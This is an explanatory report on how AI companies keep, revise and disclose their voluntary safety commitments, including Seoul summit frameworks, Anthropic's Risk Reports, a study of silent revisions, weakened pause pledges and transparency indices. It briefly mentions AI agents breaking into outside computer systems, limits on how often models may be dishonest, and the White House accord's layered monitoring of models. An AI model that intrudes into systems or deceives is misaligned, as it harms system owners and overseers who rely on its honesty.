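A zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a practice when companies that have the practice usually publicise it. Suppose 60% of companies have an insider-threat programme, but only 10% of those mention it in public. A company that says nothing still has a 57% chance of having one, so its silence is almost no evidence that it lacks one. Suppose instead that 60% of companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and 95% of those advertise it. A silent company then has only a 7% chance of having one.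 The table applies this reasoning to four results from the study.

| What the companies promised | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Weak evidence of inaction, since publishing details could help thieves |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies | Weak evidence, since the information may be confidential |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% on average | Stronger evidence, since outsiders need to know about a bounty to use it |
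| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average | Flattering, since half the companies make no such models |

Companies can't justify all their silence about model weights on security grounds. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something without helping an attacker. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, which reveals little.

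High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies that make no audio or image models received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images. The researchers also credited constructive steps even if a company did other things that worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

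The study is therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. It also assessed them only once, so it cannot show whether their disclosures improved or became outdated. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they had done about each promise, for example six months after signing. Such a report could also separate new measures from those the company would have taken anyway.

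The web page that Anthropic's Hiroshima report mostly links to covers the company's voluntary commitments, organised by subject because they overlap. This is easier to maintain than a separate report for each scheme, but readers have to work out for themselves what became of a particular promise from 2023.

### What companies owed by the Paris summit

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents. That summit opened on 10 February 2025.

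Companies also promised in the text to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and set out what they would do if a model crossed one. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

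The only deadline was for publishing the framework, and a signatory that published on 9 February 2025 and never mentioned the subject again would have met it. A company that later changed its approach had to say so publicly and give reasons, but no company had to confirm periodically that its approach was still in force.

By the time of the summit, the number of signatories had grown to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their first frameworks well before the deadline, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before it. xAI was listed with a draft. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had signed in Seoul but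 were not on the list.

Some of the missing companies may have believed they had nothing to report. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories could plausibly have said they made none. That would have been a proper answer, and without it readers cannot tell whether a company was exempt or ignored its promise.

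Google and Meta both met the Seoul deadline, but their frameworks left room for them not to do what they described. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". The Seoul text contains neither condition.

No government appears to have published a list of who met the deadline, and the commitments did not assign anyone to make one. The UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, to add the new signatories. The page lists the companies that made the commitments but does not record which of them kept them.

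The British government gave an early sign that it would not press companies in public. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

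### xAI's revised framework and Google's model card

xAI published its draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, which made it due by 10 May. The draft needed the revision. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' promises, pointed out that it applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. It also did not explain how the company would identify and carry out mitigations, which the Seoul commitments specifically require.

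xAI missed its own deadline for a new version of its framework. The Midas Project noticed within days and news coverage followed, but xAI gave no public explanation. In July the company released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. It published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline and more than six months after the one agreed in Seoul.

xAI did eventually deliver, and public criticism may have helped, although the company never gave a reason for the timing. The lapse was easy to spot because xAI had put a specific interval in a public document. Had it promised only to revise the draft "in due course", the Midas Project would have had nothing to point to in May. A company that wants to avoid such criticism can simply stop giving dates, which is an awkward incentive for any scheme that depends on them.

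Google's case was harder to judge because the parties disagreed about when the obligation began. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told journalists that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation once the model was generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts criticised the card for giving few details of the safety tests.

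In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had examined its models.

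The Seoul text calls for public transparency but does not link it to a model's release, so Google did not miss a deadline it had agreed to. But companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and people were already using this one. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can delay its safety report for as long as it likes. Google's answer about outside testing also did not resolve the complaint about publication, since the public can't read test results that a government institute doesn't publish.

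The commitments name no body that could have settled the dispute, which ended with two incompatible statements. Signing a letter gave the parliamentarians no more power over Google than any other readers had. But the complaint put Google's interpretation on record, so critics can hold the company to it when it next releases a model.

### Anthropic's promised intervals

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late. It said the extra time had let its staff get better performance out of the models, which makes a test of dangerous capabilities more reliable. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

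Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay that no outsider would otherwise have known about, which counts in its favour. Its decision to extend the interval to six months is more debatable. The change may well produce better evaluations, but lengthening an interval after missing it also makes the next miss less likely. Anthropic itself decided that the delay posed minimal risk and that the old interval was too short.

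Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. In the first report, also dated February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish a new one every three to six months, so the second was due by about 24 August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, and the press was covering it by the 15th, at least nine days before the deadline. A third report is due by about mid-February 2027.

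Anthropic changed the policy several times between the two reports, and one change was to the rules on which dates a report covers. It listed that change in the second report's section on what had changed since the first. The February rules may no longer apply, so checking whether the next report is on time requires the current version of the policy.

According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its second report that for 11 months it had not run its bioweapon classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons, on exchanges between its models and contractors. An 11-month gap that ended by mid-August 2026 must have begun by mid-September 2025, before Anthropic published its first Risk Report. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report, so readers who trusted that verdict were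 too reassured for about six months.

The February report would have failed a check against outside evidence if outsiders had had any. But the second report corrected the first, which is the most useful thing a repeated report can do, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to volunteer the fact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his widely read AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports. He found almost all of the 186 pages meaningfully new and some of the information alarming. His assessment assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

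Readers cannot confirm that condition from the Risk Reports alone, because the reports are the company's own account of itself. The policy does provide for external review, and METR has carried out several reviews. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes one of them as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. That result is more useful than plain approval because it separates Anthropic's conclusion from the company's reasons for it.

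Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. One goal was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that at least matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared this goal complete on 6 October 2026.

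Anthropic made that judgement itself, based on a comparison with bounties it ran between April and September. But its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so an outsider can compare the promise with the claimed result without finding an old copy of the page.

Anthropic has also since promised, in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), to report every year on progress towards its charter. This is the first edition, so it is too early to tell whether the company will keep that promise or whether the second edition will contain more than updated figures.

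Anthropic's better record on dates does not prove that it is more careful than xAI or Google. It chose its own reporting intervals of three to six months and has published only two Risk Reports. Still, the six-month limit lets outsiders identify a late report, and an external reviewer gives the company a reason to address criticism from the previous review.

### The New Delhi declaration and the White House accord

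The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, a year after the Seoul deadline, would have been a natural occasion to review companies' frameworks. More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, signed the summit's New Delhi Declaration. According to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, the declaration is non-binding and has seven "pillars of action", including economic growth, AI for science, and secure and trusted AI. It set up neither regular company reporting nor a review of the promises companies had made in Seoul.

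On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

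The law firm Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

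The accord therefore creates reports, but companies don't have to publish them, and the signatories didn't set how often they are due. A reasonable argument for reporting privately to a board is that it can see confidential evidence and order managers to fix a problem, and that an auditor may write more frankly for a board than for publication. But directors answer to the company, and outsiders can't tell whether a board that received a worrying report acted on it.

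The accord set no dates at first. Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, with SpaceX attending for xAI. The White House then announced deadlines, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Only if the company names the auditor |
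| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not access | Whether an announcement appears, and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

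These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none. But only the second item requires a company to tell the public anything, and because the last one says "aim to", a board could meet in March without breaking it. None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them. A government task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, when Trump created it, or by about 1 February 2027. That is a single report by officials, and companies have no duty to contribute to it regularly.

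Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cited the accord, but it had committed to stronger outside assessment earlier in September, before the signing, so the accord probably had little influence on the decision. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who have seen that material can instead publish their conclusions and much of their reasoning.

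This arrangement could provide the outside check that the Hiroshima reports lack. METR could also say whether Anthropic had a good reason for withholding something, which would make omissions easier to interpret. How well this works will depend on how much METR may publish when it disagrees with Anthropic. Under the accord, the other five signatories can keep their auditors' findings within their own boards.

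## What companies disclose when they change their safety frameworks

To check a company's report against its promises, a reader has to know the current promises, which can change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and a reader who knew only the first could hold the company to a rule it had since dropped. Few people compare two long policies line by line, so most rely on the company's own summary of the changes.

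In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how complete those summaries are for the twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. The study is the source of the silent revision rate.

### How the study works

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every still-retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks, along with related documents and each company's account of each revision. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver two each. That makes 19 revisions, of which Zhu traced 12 in detail. For five of the other seven, Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked.

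Zhu compared the old and new versions one commitment at a time, counting as a commitment any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if the company had moved or reworded it. Zhu then classified the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. If one part became stronger and another weaker, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened. Zhu counted a commitment in the new version as an addition if the old version had no counterpart.

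A change is material if it alters any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. If a company promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks, later deleting cyberattacks is a material change, but it would not be if the list began with "for example", because the rule that the example illustrated would still stand.

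The last step is to classify how openly the company disclosed each change. The company announced a change if someone who read only its account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It partly announced the change if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. The change is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It partly announced this change, because its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that it was now promising less frequent discussions.

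Whether a partly announced change counts as silent is a matter of judgement, so Zhu calculated the rate both ways:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

For example, OpenAI's framework contained 41 commitments before the company revised it in April 2025. Nine of them did not materially change. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30, strengthened two and added ten new ones, which makes 42 material changes. It announced 18 of these changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the changes that OpenAI did not announce at all, which gives 10 / 42, or 24%.

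When OpenAI revised its safety framework, it announced that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It did not announce a change in a footnote, which says that models made by compressing or further training a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI had also promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The new version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions the difference.

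### How much the companies left out

The table covers the eight traced revisions for which a company published an account.

| New version | Items in the account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 11 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 12 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
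| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 3 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 6 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 3 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 7 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 3 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
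| All eight | 51 | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Readers of the companies' accounts would miss 64% of the material changes on the strict reading, which counts a change as disclosed only if the company described the change itself. The figure falls to 30% on the lenient reading, which also counts changes where the company named the right area but left readers to find the change themselves.

The rate also depends on what the researcher counts. A company that summarises its changes by theme will score worse if the researcher splits each theme into many commitments. Zhu also counted sections of the framework instead of commitments, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

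These totals leave out xAI, which has no rate because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Its omission shouldn't make the industry's average look better, and counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Readers can find an unannounced change by comparing the two versions, but companies don't always keep both available or give a changed document a new version label. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with an altered one under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covers. The framework then no longer clearly included models that equalled the best existing ones without exceeding them, although the Seoul commitments cover such models.

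Companies weakened existing commitments far more often than they strengthened them. Across all 12 revisions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75%. That share excludes 173 new commitments, and counting each of those as a strengthening would lower it to about 48%. However, a new commitment may not make up for the one a company dropped.

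Companies were also less likely to announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, they did not announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons rest on very few cases, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments. On the lenient reading, the shares are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies thus seem about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear that they weakened it.

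Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. One is that the people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and overlook the rest. That would explain why changelogs have gaps, but not why they omit weakened commitments more often than other changes. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation has a reason to advertise new promises and say little about loosened ones. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better but does not infer intent, since staff may just be proud of the new measures they designed. The evidence for decoupling is also indirect, because the study compares documents only with each other, not with what the companies did.

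It is less clear why some accounts are better than others. The strict rate was 61% for accounts written as lists and 70% for those written as prose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more items tended to leave less out, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that every longer list went with a lower rate). With only eight revisions, the correlation would have to reach about −0.74 to be statistically significant by the usual test. It also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. OpenAI and Microsoft both listed one item for every 3.5 material changes, yet OpenAI's strict rate was 57% and Microsoft's was 86%. The number of items probably matters less than whether each one describes a particular change. Length alone doesn't help much, since Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and still left out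 58 of 86 changes on the strict reading.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass over all 710 entries, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain or disputed ones. The checks also used Claude models. Anthropic makes these models and wrote two of the eight revisions, so a check using another company's models or independent human readers would be more convincing.

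The models agreed well on which changes were material but much less on which ones a company had announced. On a sample of 50 entries, two further Claude models' agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the accepted minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

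That line affects the strict rate, but the lenient rate changed more during the study, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries. It fell mainly because many changes first coded as silent turned out to be partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The safest reading is that companies fail to clearly describe between half and two-thirds of their material changes, and that the share they omit altogether is smaller and much less certain.

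The study also has no comparison group. Companies that revise their privacy policies or environmental standards may leave out just as much, so the figures can't show that AI companies are unusually secretive.

### Vaguer promises

A promise can also become harder to track when a company makes it less specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

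The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores were to be expected from a young industry. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so a lack of workable ideas can't fully explain the low scores. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped G42, an Emirati AI company, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%.

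Google DeepMind was one of two companies that revised their frameworks during the scoring. It had said that it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, through further testing. Under the new version, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so it could now abolish one of them without changing the framework. A company can therefore reduce its future silent revisions by writing more vaguely, which would improve Zhu's rate even though readers would know less.

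xAI published its final framework three months late, with fewer specifics than the draft. In the February 2025 draft, xAI set numerical capability thresholds and committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds and wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI may have had a good technical reason for dropping the thresholds, but it published no account of the revision.

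Stelling and colleagues point out that without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a company is backsliding, has learned that its first commitment was badly designed, or has improved its practices while simplifying its public text.

Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. By September 2026, six of the twelve companies had published newer versions than the ones Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic's score of 34%, for instance, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025.

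### The pledges to pause

Changes to companies' pledges to pause have drawn the most criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on competitors' actions. The panel isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

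Readers can check part of the finding in the texts that Zhu reproduces. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security it had in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Meta changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided strong evidence shows that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or below. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind now allows deployment decisions to take account of how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

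Anthropic explained its change at length. It said in its announcement that it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but "still achievable in the current environment", and it separated these from measures it believes the whole industry should take together. A serious argument for this approach is that a company that stops alone may lose its position to less careful rivals, and the models that worry it will be built anyway. But if companies base their safeguards on each other's, one that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow. The two positions differ mainly on whether competitors would ever respond to one company's restraint, which can't be determined from the wording of a framework.

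Other companies gave shorter reasons. Microsoft said it had changed its review interval to match regulatory obligations. Naver replaced its plan to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability definitions, but it removed the figure from one of them. That definition had described AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice its rate in 2020–2024.

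Companies generally disclosed their most controversial changes. Zhu counts Meta's new rule, OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's retreat from its unilateral pause as announced. An earlier change at Anthropic received less attention. Its first policy, from 2023, made a general commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce interim risk, although it kept a narrower commitment to pause training. Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's account of the revision. A reader who relied on the announcements would have thought the retreat began in February 2026, about 16 months later than it did.

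### What California and the European Union require

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has required large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

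SB 53 therefore gives legal backing to documents that began as voluntary promises. But the law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company that weakens one commitment in a long framework could argue that it has not materially modified the whole. In June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models may be dishonest in a standard test and adopted general criteria for acceptable risk instead. Zhu found no account of that revision. Whether SB 53 required one depends partly on what counts as a material modification.

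The European Union's rules require more detail, but the public sees less of it. Companies can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following the code is not conclusive proof. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must cover any instances in which the company did not follow the framework, and the reasons. This is close to the periodic self-report that the Seoul commitments lacked.

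Each update must include a changelog that describes "how and why" the company changed the framework. The company must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days. The public has no right to this copy, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks only "as necessary".

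Such rules had a side effect at Microsoft, which cut its promised reviews from two a year to one when it aligned itself with its legal obligations. California and the EU code both require at least one review a year.

### Why silence did not fall, and what might reduce it

In Zhu's sample, the silent revision rate rose after January 2026, from 60% for the three earlier revisions to 67% for the five later ones on the strict reading, and from 23% to 35% on the lenient one. It should have fallen if the duty to justify changes made revisions easier to follow.

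The sample is far too small to show that the law failed. The companies also differ between the two periods, since OpenAI appears only before the law took effect and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only after. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The EU code, which dates from July 2025, makes the division between the periods even less clear.

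Still, much improvement seems unlikely, because a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. In March 2026, Anthropic revised its compliance framework, the separate document that tracks its duties under SB 53. It wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories to "better align" them with its evolving threat models and capability assessments. Readers can't tell from this justification whether Anthropic made any tier stricter or looser. They can't compare the texts either, because Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu looked for them.

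Zhu proposes that regulators require companies to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. As a test, Zhu traced the changes in version 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but the two written summaries published with it did not clearly describe two of them.

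The proposal would take companies little effort, since word processors produce redlines automatically. But a redline gives a fixed typo the same prominence as a dropped safeguard, and Anthropic's did not state whether the two changes that its summaries had left unclear strengthened or weakened the framework. A list that labels each change as a strengthening or a weakening would be more useful, because readers tend to notice the changes that a company points out, as the research on American securities filings found. However, the company would decide which changes are material and how to label them. Readers would therefore need both the list, to find the important changes quickly, and the redline, to check that the list is complete.

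The AI Office already receives the frameworks and changelogs of every signatory to the EU code, so it could calculate each signatory's silent revision rate without a new law. It would also see the versions that companies no longer display, which outside researchers cannot recover.

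## Yearly questionnaires that outside researchers send to AI companies

A changelog covers only the promises a company has chosen to make. Outside researchers can choose the questions, put similar ones to every company and name those that don't reply. Two groups have done this repeatedly, though neither can make a company answer. Academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score how much AI companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute, whose panel criticised the weakened pause pledges, grades their safety practices.

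### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large AI models that companies train on broad data and use for many purposes. The academics' index has 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose about its main model or its practices. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its indicators into three groups. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tests it, and the other 36 concern how people use it after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports. A model that has already seen the test questions will look more capable than it is. No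 company adequately disclosed this overlap in 2025.

The researchers have changed how they collect the information. In 2023 they gathered what 10 companies had already published, scored it and let the companies contest the scores. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies hadn't published before. They asked again in 2025, but only seven of the 13 companies they scored submitted a report. They compiled the information on the other six themselves and used an AI agent to search for documents they might have missed.

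| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies for seven, researchers for six |

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points, almost to its original level, partly because the researchers wrote harder questions. According to the website of the Stanford centre that hosts the project (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), they set stricter requirements for several indicators so that the disclosures would be useful. They also replaced many indicators. Only three of the 16 indicators on usage data, the model's impact and its permitted behaviour come from earlier editions. Another 12 cover how companies acquire training data, including what they pay for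 licensed material. Companies had scored poorly on data in both earlier editions, so more detailed questions about it could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive.

The researchers also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been half as large.

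Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. AI21 Labs, Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost fewer than 10, while IBM and Writer gained. The median company lost five or six points, which the new questions alone could explain. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which lost about half its score, or Mistral, which lost more than two-thirds.

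IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of the new questions. IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. But it sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, the next two in the ranking. Business customers may want such information before they sign a contract, and a company that builds its products for consumers has less to gain from supplying it. IBM's example therefore may not show that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much with as little difficulty.

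The clearest evidence that companies withdrew information comes from questions that stayed much the same. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures, although the researchers had left the indicators on computing power largely unchanged. The company had produced such figures a year earlier, so it probably didn't leave them out for lack of knowledge. AI21 Labs still scored 66, far above its 25 in 2023, which shows that a company can stop answering particular questions even after becoming much more open overall.

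### Companies that stopped reporting

According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. Fourteen companies reported in 2024 and the researchers contacted 23 in 2025, so these shares work out to 14 of 19 companies and 7 of 23.

All seven companies that reported in 2025 had also reported in 2024. Of the nine 2024 reporters that were scored again in 2025, only Mistral and Anthropic stopped. Much of the steep fall in the overall share therefore came from newly contacted companies that did not report. But the researchers did not score the other five 2024 reporters again. If those five are included, only half of the 2024 reporters reported again. At least one of the five, the German company Aleph Alpha, had changed its business considerably by then.

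The number of companies that take part is a poor measure of how much they disclose. Mistral and Anthropic both left the researchers to compile their information, but Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost five. Anthropic already published a lot, so the researchers could find most of what a report would have contained. Ignoring the questionnaire therefore mainly hurt the company that had published less elsewhere. Meta submitted a report and still lost 29 points.

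### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 grades, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade. It doesn't weight the indicators, so each expert decides how much each one matters.

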